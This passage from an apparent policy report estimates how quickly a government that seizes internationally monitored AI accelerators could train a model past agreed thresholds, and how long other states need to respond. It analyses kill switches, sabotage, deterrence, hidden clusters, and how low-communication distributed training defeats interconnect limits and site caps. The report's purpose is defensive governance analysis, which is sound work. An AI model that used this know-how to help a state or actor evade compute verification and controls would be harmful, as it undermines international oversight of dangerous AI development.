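### What a host gains from seized weights

All these numbers describe training from nothing. A host that seizes a working data centre will probably not have to start there.

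Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can run the model or train it further. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the big data centres would keep running existing models, so they would hold those models' weights. Operators could encrypt the weights in storage, but the accelerators have to decrypt them to run the models, and a host in physical control of the machines would have time to look for a way to extract them.

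Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, and post-training is anything after it. The draft has a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, and any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts towards it. Scher and colleagues explain that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these models already had public weights, so governments could not stop people from using them, but could stop large modifications. Scher and colleagues do not claim to know that 10^23 FLOP of further training is harmless. MIRI concedes that how post-training affects capability is much less well understood than how pre-training does.

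The limited evidence suggests that post-training can achieve a lot. DeepSeek built R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, by post-training V3. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and 3 × 10^24 for V3, which implies that the upgrade took about 10^24, though the true difference could be much smaller because both totals are rounded. GPT-5 is another example, since OpenAI made it better than GPT-4.5 with less total training. If R1 is typical, 10^23 is a cautious limit, because a host would need several times as much for a similar improvement.

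Further training is only one way to reuse a model. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four techniques for reaching frontier capability below a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding a model
- spending far more computation than usual when running a model

All but the last require an earlier model to build on. A host could also use the seized model to write training material for a new one, a technique called distillation.

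Seizing a company's private weights may give a host only a limited advantage over using weights anyone can download. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar for other capabilities, a host that seized private weights would be about half a year ahead of a state that used public ones. That is a large lead if the danger lies just beyond the current frontier. But a host could get most of the benefit from public weights, so a cap that assumes training from scratch is hard to justify for any host, even one with no private weights at its site.

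Keep the Future Human would count the original model's training towards a fine-tuned model's total, and the larger model's training towards a distilled model's. This is sensible for deciding whether a finished model is over a limit, but a breakout time calculation should count only the FLOP still to be done, because a host that seizes a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP does not have to repeat that work. If 10^23 FLOP remain, 1,000 H100-equivalents need 1.2 days instead of 11.7, and the cap for a given response time falls to a tenth of its size.

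### A run already under way

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors from the United States and China must both agree in writing before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP starts, and the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model or order a pause. These controls would not stop a host that had expelled the inspectors. It could resume training from the last saved copy and would need only enough computation to finish the run.

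If the threshold is T and the host has completed a fraction f of it, the remaining work is (1 − f) × T. A host that took over a run of 10^24 FLOP at the halfway point would need another 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and its breakout time would be half as long as if it had started from scratch.

Half is an arbitrary choice, and much less could remain. The draft allows approved runs of up to 10^24, so a government could wait until one had almost finished and be a few minutes from the threshold when it acted. The remainder is at least the threshold minus the largest run that the parties allow, so they could guarantee a remainder of 5 × 10^23 by approving nothing above 5 × 10^23. Two half-finished runs can't be combined into a complete one because each produces a different model, so only the most advanced run on a host's territory matters.

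Exemptions widen the gap. The technical body may permit runs above 10^24 for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A narrow medical model may be a poor starting point for a general one, but the exemptions also cover "safety evaluations", which could involve general models. Under the more centralised design, the international organisation might train models more capable than any country could build alone. The country hosting its site could seize a half-trained model better than any other in the world, and the other states could infer almost nothing from a 10^24 threshold about how long they had to respond.

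### Running models without training them

A host that seized accelerators could also skip training and use them from the first hour to run many copies of an existing model, as research assistants or hackers. This would add nothing to a count of training FLOP, and none of the legal thresholds that Ansari examined addresses inference.

Heavier inference can also make up for less training. A model gives better answers if it reasons for longer, or if a program samples many answers and picks the best. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that does much more computation per answer. This matters for seizures because a host that finishes a smaller training run can then use all the seized accelerators for inference. That is a further reason to prefer a training threshold nearer 10^24 FLOP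 than 10^26.

An earlier companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), suggests that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as the two come to look alike. Scher and colleagues accept a related limit on their own proposal, which is meant to take effect before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or one that can do much of AI research. After that, they say, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

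Outsiders can't easily judge how close current models are. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as productive as if they worked 1.6 times faster, but that overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because it also depends on computing power for experiments. By those figures, a host using seized copies for research would have gained a modest amount. The estimate was rough, and companies have released several stronger models since.

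Accelerators are also becoming more useful for running AI agents. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A cap written in H100-equivalents would therefore allow more copies of an agent to run each year, even if no host added a chip.

A limit on inference has to be a rate, because inference can continue indefinitely. Keep the Future Human proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running an AI system, which is the full 16-bit speed of about 101,000 H100s (this report's arithmetic). The limit applies to a system rather than a country, but it is one of the few published numbers that translates directly into a quantity of accelerators. Nobody seems to have worked out how many copies of a given model would be dangerous if a hostile government ran them, or for how long it would have to run them.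 Without that estimate, there is no threshold from which to calculate a country's cap on inference, and a cap based on training can't be assumed to prevent this danger.

### Assumed thresholds for a seizure

The table gives a working threshold for each of three ways of training after a seizure. These thresholds are assumptions based on the MIRI draft's limits, not on measurements of danger. A party that believes the true thresholds are ten times higher can multiply the resulting caps by ten.

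| Starting point | Assumed threshold (FLOP) | Basis of the assumption | Time on 1,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^24 | the draft's ban on training | 11.7 days |
| A run already half finished | 5 × 10^23 | half of 10^24; could be close to zero if the host picks its moment | 5.8 days |
| Weights of an existing frontier model | 10^23 | the draft's limit on post-training | 1.2 days |

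## How much time other states need to respond to a seizure

A host that seizes accelerators can train until somebody stops it. The response time, R, runs from the seizure to the moment other states have stopped the run. The host loses the first part of that period to its start-up delay, S, while it gets the machines ready, so it can compute for R − S. A share of the pool is small enough if

time to reach the threshold > R − S

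If the delay before training starts (S) is longer than the other states' response time (R), they act before the run begins, and the size of the host's share does not matter for training. A given delay helps most when the other states respond quickly. With a 7-day response, a 5-day delay leaves the host 2 days of computing, so it could safely hold 3.5 times as many accelerators as with no delay. With a 90-day response, the same delay would allow only 6% more (this report's arithmetic).

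The deadlines in the MIRI draft and past disputes over nuclear sites give some evidence about R. There is less evidence about S, and several of the figures below are this report's assumptions.

### Noticing the seizure and agreeing on what it is

Other states should notice a seizure within minutes or hours at a site with inspectors and cameras. If they just lose contact with the site, someone has to go and check. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspection teams should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights, so allowing a day seems reasonable.

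Agreeing that the event is a seizure could take much longer. The host would probably offer an innocent explanation, such as a bomb threat or a spy among the inspectors, and promise to let the inspectors back in the next week. Satellites could show that the building was still drawing power, but not whether it was training a model or only running chatbots. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computations without cooperation. Spying and satellites reveal broader activity, such as a country's investment in chips and electricity.

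The MIRI draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, but shortened the deadline because AI advances quickly. They say five days may still be too long. It would certainly be too long for a large host, because a government with about 2,300 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time (this report's arithmetic). The draft's Executive Council can also call a challenge inspection, after which the host has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites.

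Two other provisions would shorten the argument. The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, whatever the government says. It also requires operators to switch off accelerators whose use the technical body can't verify. The parties could therefore treat the loss of access as the violation, without proving what the machines were doing. They might agree in advance that 24 hours without inspectors or camera signals counts as a seizure. However, an earthquake or a damaged cable could cause a false alarm. A host could also stage a few harmless interruptions until the others stopped taking them seriously.

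### Deciding to act

Under the draft, any party with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber operations, seizing clusters and military strikes, without the Executive Council's prior agreement. It must publish its reasons as soon as security permits, and the council reviews the action afterwards. A veto could therefore deny a response the council's approval but could not forbid it. Most of the delay would come from inside the few governments able to act.

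Governments responded slowly in the cases that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents. United Nations inspectors began overseeing the destruction of Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the bombing campaign over Iraq's non-compliance did not begin until 1998. Iran started to exceed the limits of its nuclear deal in 2019, and Israel did not launch its airstrikes until June 2025. North Korea had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the Security Council imposed sanctions on it in 2006, after a nuclear test.

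None of those governments believed it had only days to act, so the record probably overstates how long they would take in a real emergency. A shorter interval may be more informative. In 2025, American aircraft joined the attack on Iran nine days after Israel began it, although the US government had worried about the target for years.

States could save time by deciding in advance who may order a response and on what evidence. But they would find it hard to rely on one another's preparations. Harack and colleagues rate an agreement on detecting and responding to computational emergencies as unverifiable today, and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious effort.

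### What delays the host

A government that plans a seizure chooses the date and can do much of the work in advance, so its start-up delay depends on the work that remains after its soldiers enter the building.

Experienced staff are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They cite the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. The United States and China are home to most frontier developers and would have little trouble finding a team. Another host might need to recruit one, which could alert other states, because the draft provides for interviews with former AI researchers and checks on where they work. But a run of 10^24 FLOP is much smaller than a frontier run, so more people could manage it.

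Power should cause no delay at a site that already runs AI models, since the electricity and cooling are in place. Bringing stored accelerators into use or equipping another building for them would take much longer.

The network might be a bigger obstacle. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires much faster links between accelerators than inference does. The draft lets the technical body restrict those links, and Scher and colleagues point out that low-bandwidth cables would in effect limit the chips to inference. A host would then have to rewire the site before a large run. This could take days for 1,000 accelerators and weeks for 100,000, though both figures are assumptions, and a host could save time by stockpiling the equipment. Slow cables are probably the most useful way for an agreement to create delay, because inspectors can see them. They would help less if developers learned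 to train efficiently over slow connections. Harack and colleagues assume, to be pessimistic, that training spread over several data centres will lose little efficiency.

The host can prepare software and data on ordinary computers before the seizure. If it takes over a site during an approved training run, the code and data are already there.

Gaining control of the machines is the least predictable step. It might take hours if the operator's staff cooperated, but far longer if they refused, if they had locked the systems before leaving, or if a remote shut-off had worked.

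A prepared host with a working, well-connected site could plausibly start within a day. A host that had to rewire the building and lacked experienced staff might need several weeks. These totals are assumptions too, and the other parties have no good way to know in advance which kind of host they face.

### Sanctions, parts and power

Governments can announce sanctions within days, but sanctions put pressure on a government without stopping its machines. Critics of the Iran deal thought that new sanctions would need more than a year to take effect, and the training run would be over long before that. The draft lists trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council as steps to try before force, except in emergencies. An open seizure of a large site would almost always be an emergency. The prospect of sanctions might still discourage a host from seizing a site.

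Withholding parts would take even longer to work. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to dozens of countries, so the legal tools exist. But accelerators usually last a few years, and a host could strip idle machines for spares during a training run of a few weeks.

Cutting off electricity would stop the run almost at once, but the power usually comes from the host's own grid. A neighbour that supplied much of that power could cut its supply within minutes, at least until the host started its generators. Other states would have to attack power stations or transmission lines, which might also supply homes and hospitals.

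### Remote shut-off

A working shut-off would be the fastest response, since it could take effect in seconds. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded how ready such controls were. Controls installed in a data centre, including kill switches, were graded "high", which means that no technological hurdle remains. Controls inside the chips and software controls were both graded "low", which means that they lack even working prototypes. These grades are discouraging because a host that seizes a data centre also takes over any switch in the building, and the controls that would be hardest for it to remove are the least developed.

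Progress in 2026 consisted mostly of written proposals. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, engineers had largely not examined the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on. In June 2026, MIRI published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that proposes a monitoring system for quick installation in existing data centres and invites other researchers to say where they disagree, including about the threats the system should withstand. Scher and colleagues think that less secure controls might be available within months. Robust controls would take two to five years to develop and another one or two to retrofit to chips whose location is known, or three to seven years in all (this report's arithmetic).

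A shut-off can also fail if the host can block its use. The draft lets the Executive Council deactivate chips remotely, but the council needs consensus, so a host on the council could veto the shutdown of its own accelerators. Mutual killswitches would avoid this because the United States and China could each act alone. Under a licensing scheme, other states would only need to stop renewing the host's licences, so they would not have to decide anything quickly. If each licence lasted seven days and the locks held, a seized chip would stop within seven days of its last renewal. Shorter licences would stop it sooner, but would make a communications failure more likely to shut down honest users.

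### Sabotage and attack

A cyberattack can take effect immediately, but the attacker often has to gain access long beforehand. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet program to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, so intelligence agencies have the skills, but a host that expects an attack can disconnect the seized site from outside networks. An attack that only interrupts the training run achieves little, because the host restarts from its last saved copy, and a three-day outage delays it by about three days. Quietly corrupting the training might delay it more, since the host could spend days on work it later had to discard.

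Air or missile strikes could follow within hours of an order if the forces were already in range. The weapons are mature, and the register of sites would list the targets' locations. Barnett and colleagues consider it technically fairly easy to shut down an AI that runs only in data centres, but they are discussing emergencies such as a runaway AI, in which the authorities may control the building. A strike on a hostile host can fail if the host has effective air defences, has buried its accelerators or has spread them over many sites. The attacker may also fear retaliation. Scher and colleagues expect little collateral damage from disabling a data centre but still treat force as a last resort.

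A partial strike can gain time. Suppose a strike destroys 90% of a host's 1,000 H100-equivalents halfway through a training run of 10^24 FLOP. The rest of the run would then take about 58 days instead of about 6 (this report's arithmetic). However, the host might have copies of the half-trained model elsewhere and could continue on any other accelerators it owned, so the response is complete only when the host has too few accelerators left to finish the run.

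### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of a response could prevent a seizure if the host believed it. *Superintelligence Strategy* applies the same idea to preventive sabotage. A state that builds a highly capable AI endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system, so they are likely to threaten sabotage, which might range from covert interference with training runs to physical damage. A government that expects its project to fail has little reason to start it. The paper compares this with nuclear deterrence and argues that it could be stable if states maintain it, for example by deliberately leaving AI infrastructure vulnerable.

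Some critics doubt that the conditions for deterrence hold. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), whose title refers to the strategy of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, cites an article in which Yudkowsky urged the parties to a moratorium to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such a threat assumes that other states can recognise and interrupt some stage of AI progress, and that doing so would prevent AI smarter than humans. Proponents of the more centralised design add that states could respond by spreading out or hardening their data centres. They also worry that a nuclear-armed state afraid of a rival's AI might escalate from conventional to nuclear missiles.

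Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and they look to stabilising measures to manage the danger. This is a good argument that states would want to respond, but it does not show that they would respond in time.

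A monitored pool removes part of the difficulty that critics raise, because other states can recognise the expulsion of inspectors much more easily than a dangerous stage of research. Whether they can interrupt the run in time depends on its length. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a host passes 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours, so other states could only threaten to punish it afterwards. With 1,000, it needs 11.7 days, and a threat to destroy the machines before then is believable if other states have prepared. Deterrence by sabotage therefore seems to need a cap, at least against open seizure.

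### Scrapping the accelerators instead

All these responses have to work within days or weeks because the accelerators already exist. This strengthens the objection that Scher and colleagues raise against their own plan. If the parties scrapped the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, and other states could rely on slow methods such as sanctions.

They reply that strong verification and enforcement would be enough. They also want a plan that governments might accept, and they admit that they may not have struck the best balance. Verification helps little once a host has openly expelled the inspectors, so for seizures their reply depends almost entirely on the political will to enforce the agreement. That is a weak basis for leaving any host with 100,000 accelerators, but a more reasonable one if each host has few enough that enforcement has time to work.

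Scrapping accelerators without closing the factories would achieve little. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, manufacturers would replace the whole stock in about seven months (this report's arithmetic). Barnett and colleagues also describe the reverse policy, a moratorium on making new AI chips. They write that rival states could easily check compliance, and that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades if governments adopted it soon enough. It would not lengthen the breakout time of a host that seized existing accelerators, but it would stop the pool from growing while the old chips wore out.

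### Response times of 7, 30 and 90 days

The table divides three possible response times into steps. The step lengths are this report's assumptions, informed by the draft's deadlines and the events of 2025.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Agreeing that it is a seizure | 1 day | 7 days | 20 days |
| Deciding | 2 days | 12 days | 35 days |
| Stopping the run | 3 days | 10 days | 30 days |
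| **Response time** | **7 days** | **30 days** | **90 days** |

A response in 7 days requires almost everything to be ready beforehand. The parties must already have agreed that a day without access counts as a seizure, and at least one government must have decided under what conditions it will act. That government also needs forces within range, or the accelerators need a shut-off that still works after a seizure. The other states can't wait the five days the host has to explain itself, so they prepare to strike while they ask for an explanation. A response this fast is most plausible against a host that has no nuclear weapons or powerful ally.

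Thirty days is enough for the draft's procedure, which gives the host five days to explain itself and one day to admit challenge inspectors. Governments then have 12 days to consult and issue an ultimatum, and 10 days to act, a period close to the interval between the Israeli and American strikes on Iran. For a host that others are able and willing to attack, 30 days seems the best starting point, although the responses to Iraq and Iran took far longer.

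Ninety days is enough time to dispute the facts, try sanctions and assemble a military force. For the United States or China, it is the most one could reasonably assume, and it depends on the hopeful view that threats and economic pressure would make either government stop within three months. Nothing in the record of Iraq, Iran or North Korea supports that view.

These figures are calculated without subtracting a start-up delay. A host that had prepared in secret might need only hours to begin, so it is safer to set S to zero and treat any real delay as a safety margin. An agreement that required every host to use slow cables could justify subtracting a few days, provided inspectors had tested how long rewiring takes.

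## Site caps, country caps and what a host can add

An agreement could limit the accelerators in each building, in each country, or both. A national government can seize every site on its territory at once, so a limit per building does not on its own cap the total it could seize, though it suits inspectors, who work building by building. If a country hosts 20 sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each, other states have to plan for the seizure of all 20,000.

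Those 20,000 are as dangerous as a single large site only if separate sites can train one model together. If they can't, each site has to complete a run alone, which takes 11.7 days for 10^24 FLOP, and a site cap serves the same purpose as a country cap. If they can train together without loss, the host needs about 14 hours for the same run (this report's arithmetic). A host could also truck the accelerators to one place, but it would need a building with enough power and cooling, and the move would take up much of its time.

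### Why accelerators need fast links to train together

Developers usually spread a training run by giving several groups of accelerators a copy of the model and different examples to learn from. Each group computes an adjustment to the model's weights, and the groups average their adjustments before taking the next step. *Agora* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as one cluster of identical accelerators in one place, with delays of a few microseconds and connections of hundreds of gigabits per second. One slow or broken device can stall the whole run.

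The internet is far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion adjustable numbers, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of adjustments would take about eight days, and the run needs some 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

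A host therefore needs either much faster links between its sites or a way of training that exchanges much less.

Companies can build links between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run across 23 data centres in the eastern United States, connected by a ring of 4,800 km of dedicated fibre-optic cable. Each batch of examples would take about 5 seconds to process, and each exchange between sites about 0.22 seconds. Even if every accelerator sat idle during the exchanges, the run would take at most 5% longer than at one site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has built this network, but Nvidia has tested training a large model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

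Equipment makers expect demand for such links. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Google, Cisco and Marvell were working in 2026 on networks that join separate buildings or campuses, because single sites run short of electricity and cooling. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one big campus when they can get enough power for it. Commercial owners might already have linked a host's largest sites. An agreement could ban such links, leaving the host with the ordinary connections that each site uses to serve customers.

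### Training that exchanges updates rarely

In DiLoCo, a training method published in 2023, every site starts from the same copy of the model and trains alone, perhaps for hundreds of steps. Each site then sends the others the difference between its new copy and the old one. The sites average these differences, apply the result to the shared model and start again. According to Epoch AI, the sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. Later methods also compress the differences, for example by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later exchange.

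The largest demonstration so far used volunteers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) over ordinary internet connections, with up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Participants alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, so the accelerators were working 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's older Llama-2-70B, but did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues note that the two models learned from different data, so the comparison is loose.

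Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts that run at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and calls it the largest published run based on DiLoCo. That is almost half the MIRI draft's proposed ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

A host would have an easier job than these volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by one large company across its own clusters. A host resembles the company because it controls every site and can probably get better connections. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), which it considers fairly achievable with existing connections between data centres.

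The closest precedent for a government joining its own sites to train a model is the work of the three US nuclear-weapons laboratories. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that they continued training Meta's Llama 3 models, up to the 70-billion-parameter version, with a third of the documents at each laboratory. They later moved the system to classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan, and used it on their own data. Further training of an existing model is easier than training one from scratch, but it is also what a host with seized weights would want to do.

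Bandwidth is a minor obstacle for a run as small as 10^24 FLOP. The cheapest arrangement that Rahman found for this size trains a model of 91 billion parameters. Sending one uncompressed update for that model over a 10 Gbps business connection takes about five minutes, or about two seconds with the compression that Lidin and colleagues used (this report's arithmetic).

The bigger problem is lower model quality. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average can be worse than any one of them. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) linked three supercomputers to train one small model and spent only 6% of the time on communication. After the same number of steps, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unfamiliar text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a run at a single site.

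### What fraction of the computing power survives

The loss can be expressed as a linking factor, which is the effective computing power of the linked sites divided by their combined total. With a factor of two-thirds, eight sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each can do as much as one site of about 5,300.

Epoch AI reads the published experiments as showing that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the FLOP. It extrapolates, "naively" in its own word, to a loss of five-sixths at 10,000 sites. Rahman's simulator multiplies several losses together. Long gaps between exchanges cause a loss of 2% to 10%, and compression causes a loss of about 1%. The largest loss comes from averaging copies of the model that learned from different data. It leaves between 15% and 90% of the computing power, depending mainly on the number of copies and the size of the model.

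| Linked sites | Linking factor | Estimate and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | Rahman: tiny sites, 100 Mbps |
| 7 | 0.60 | Rahman: tiny sites, 100 Mbps |
| 8 | 0.67 | Epoch AI: from published experiments |
| 23 | 0.95 or more | Epoch AI: dedicated fibre |
| 34 | 0.37 | Rahman: tiny sites, 100 Mbps |
| 625 | 0.15 | Rahman: tiny sites, 100 Mbps |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | Epoch AI: naive extrapolation |

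At 1 Gbps, 16 tiny sites with at most 16 H100-equivalents each keep 82%. These numbers are rough, because the experiments behind Rahman's model had no more than 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, and the simulation extrapolates to as many as 250 times more copies. Real data centres would probably do better, because Rahman found that larger sites and faster connections both help.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports more optimistic results. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained on eight separate groups of accelerators matched models trained on a single cluster in text and image tests, with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Test scores may be too coarse to reveal a loss that Epoch AI would count, but the result suggests that a factor of two-thirds for eight sites does not understate the host's difficulties and might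 overstate them.

With that factor, eight pooled sites of 1,000 accelerators reach 10^24 FLOP in about 2.2 days, compared with 1.5 days for a single site of 8,000 and 11.7 days for any of the eight alone (this report's arithmetic). A site cap of 1,000 that seemed to guarantee more than a week before a developer reached that total would guarantee only about two days if the developer pooled eight sites. On Epoch AI's extrapolation, each doubling of the number of sites raises their combined output by about 75%.

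Distance hinders other uses of a seized pool even less. In post-training that teaches a model to reason, most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which separate machines can do. The company Prime Intellect spread one such run over more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI. Copies of a finished model can run with no link to one another.

So the main limit has to apply to the country's total. The host may have undisclosed fast links, so a cautious party would set the linking factor to 1 and treat any loss as a margin of safety.

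### MIRI's simulation and its definition of a cluster

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built the simulator to study secret networks, not seizures. The MIRI draft's 16-chip registration threshold applies to clusters. Accelerators count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers total more than 25 Gbps, or if they work together on a task. MIRI chose 25 Gbps because it is slower than the links inside AI data centres but faster than almost any home or office connection, so ordinary people would not exceed it by accident.

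The simulation estimated what a rich developer could train in about two years on clusters just below the size threshold, connected at 100 Mbps. Two clusters, costing $1.6 million, were enough to pass 10^24 FLOP. Passing 10^25 took 34 clusters and about $31 million, and passing 10^26 took more than 4,700 clusters and $3.8 billion. The draft already banned this, but as MIRI points out, the owner of one small cluster could deny that it was part of a larger training run.

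In April 2026 MIRI responded by adding a limit on memory. A cluster now also needs registering if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory limits the size of the model that each cluster can hold, and some accelerators have a lot of memory relative to their speed. The new definition reduces the largest model an unregistered cluster can hold from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader now has to run roughly five times as many clusters to get a model of the same quality. Rahman estimates that this raises the cost of a secret 10^25 run by about 50%, and MIRI said in its April summary that it nearly doubles the cost at frontier scale. Neither claims that it makes evasion impossible. The hope is that more sites mean more purchases and more technicians, any of whom might reveal the run.

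The same techniques weaken a safeguard inside registered sites. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 accelerators, with fast links inside each group and outside links that can carry a chatbot's answers but not training updates. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* acknowledges that training with infrequent data exchanges threatens the core assumption of such limits. A host that seized 1,000 accelerators in eight groups could treat each group as a separate site and start training at perhaps two-thirds of full speed, without waiting days to rewire the building.

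Limiting clusters to very slow connections would still help. In Rahman's simulation, cutting each connection from 100 to 10 Mbps raised the number of clusters needed for 10^25 FLOP from 34 to about 3,100. Rahman considers such limits hopeless against hidden clusters because fast internet is sold everywhere, so the limits could help only at registered sites.

### What a site cap still does

A site cap protects against seizures that the national government has not ordered. A mutinous army unit, a provincial governor or an armed group might take one data centre. At a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, the national government would have more than a week to retake the site before they finished a training run of 10^24 FLOP. At a site of 100,000, it would have less than three hours. For a host with a real risk of civil war or a coup, this is a good reason to cap sites as well as the country.

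A site cap also makes a national seizure more complicated. The government has to brief more soldiers and technicians, which makes it more likely that somebody warns a foreign embassy or that an operator locks the machines before the soldiers arrive. It then has to install the same software at every site and get the exchanges between sites working. This might delay an unprepared host by a few days, though that is only a guess. A careful host could rehearse on a few unregistered machines, so other states should not rely on the delay.

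For a military response, each small site has fewer buildings and power lines to hit, but there are more sites, and losing one no longer stops the run. Douillard and colleagues designed their method so that the remaining groups carry on when one fails. In their simulation of the breakdowns expected among 1.2 million chips, a system of eight groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that can also shrink and regrow after failures. Destroying one of eight equal sites would remove about an eighth of the host's computing power, whereas one successful strike on the power supply of a single large site might shut down all of it. Attackers could try to cut the communications instead, but compressed updates are small enough for ordinary broadband.

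Low site caps also make guarding and inspection more work. A country hosting 100,000 H100-equivalents with a cap of 1,000 per site would need at least 100 sites. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock takes about ten employees per site, allowing for shifts and holidays, or 1,000 in all (this report's assumptions). One large site would need more than two inspectors on duty, but far fewer than 200. Each small site also needs its own cameras and power meters, and is another place from which accelerators can go missing. The MIRI draft would instead lead to fewer, larger facilities, which seems the better choice for countries with a stable government.

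### Accelerators outside the pool

A host can add accelerators that it never declared. If inspectors count 1,000 H100-equivalents at a country's registered sites and the country has another 1,000 undeclared in a warehouse, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in 5.8 days instead of 11.7.

The new training methods make these additions easier. Douillard and colleagues mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run, and added groups of accelerators to a run in progress, without hurting the model's quality. A host could start training on the seized machines and connect the hidden ones as they became ready, even if the hidden ones were older or of a different make.

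Large clusters are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. MIRI's researchers think data centres with 100,000 accelerators are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Chance of finding it, in MIRI's view | Time to 10^24 FLOP without any seizure |
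|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | easy | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | likely fairly easy | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | unclear | 11.7 days |
| 100 | on the edge of quite difficult | 117 days |

A host with a hidden cluster of 1,000 accelerators (the 1,000 row) could finish a 10^24 run in secret in under two weeks, without seizing anything. A cap on the pool does not prevent this, so it is useful only if other measures keep the hidden stock well below the amount the cap allows. Ten hidden clusters of 100 could also be combined, with a linking factor of about 0.64 on Epoch AI's extrapolation, and would need about 18 days for the same run (this report's arithmetic).

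Hidden accelerators may matter more before a seizure than after it. A hidden cluster of 100 accelerators completes half of a 10^24 run in 58 days. The host can then copy the unfinished model to 1,000 seized accelerators, which finish the run in another 5.8 days. If the hidden cluster had started only on the day of the seizure, it would have shortened the run by about one day.

Tracking accelerators might work better than searching for data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend it because many data centres can act as one, covert sites may be hard to detect, and few companies make the chips. Inspectors would count the existing accelerators once, install cameras to check that none leave, and follow new ones from the factory. Epoch AI put the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, so a first count that missed even 1% would leave out 157,000, many times more than a dangerous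 training run needs. MIRI considered registering the largest sites first and the smaller ones later, but noted that a slower schedule would give governments more time to hide chips.

Smuggling after the first count is a smaller but continuing problem. Rahman recommends a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers, surprise inspections and scrutiny of large purchases, and rates how well several measures would work against private evaders and against governments. Rahman rates a registry with location checks "high" against private evaders but "medium" against governments, and rates no measure higher than "medium" against governments. Whistleblower programmes rate "low" against governments. Location checks also need hardware that existing accelerators lack, so older chips will stay hard to trace until they wear out.

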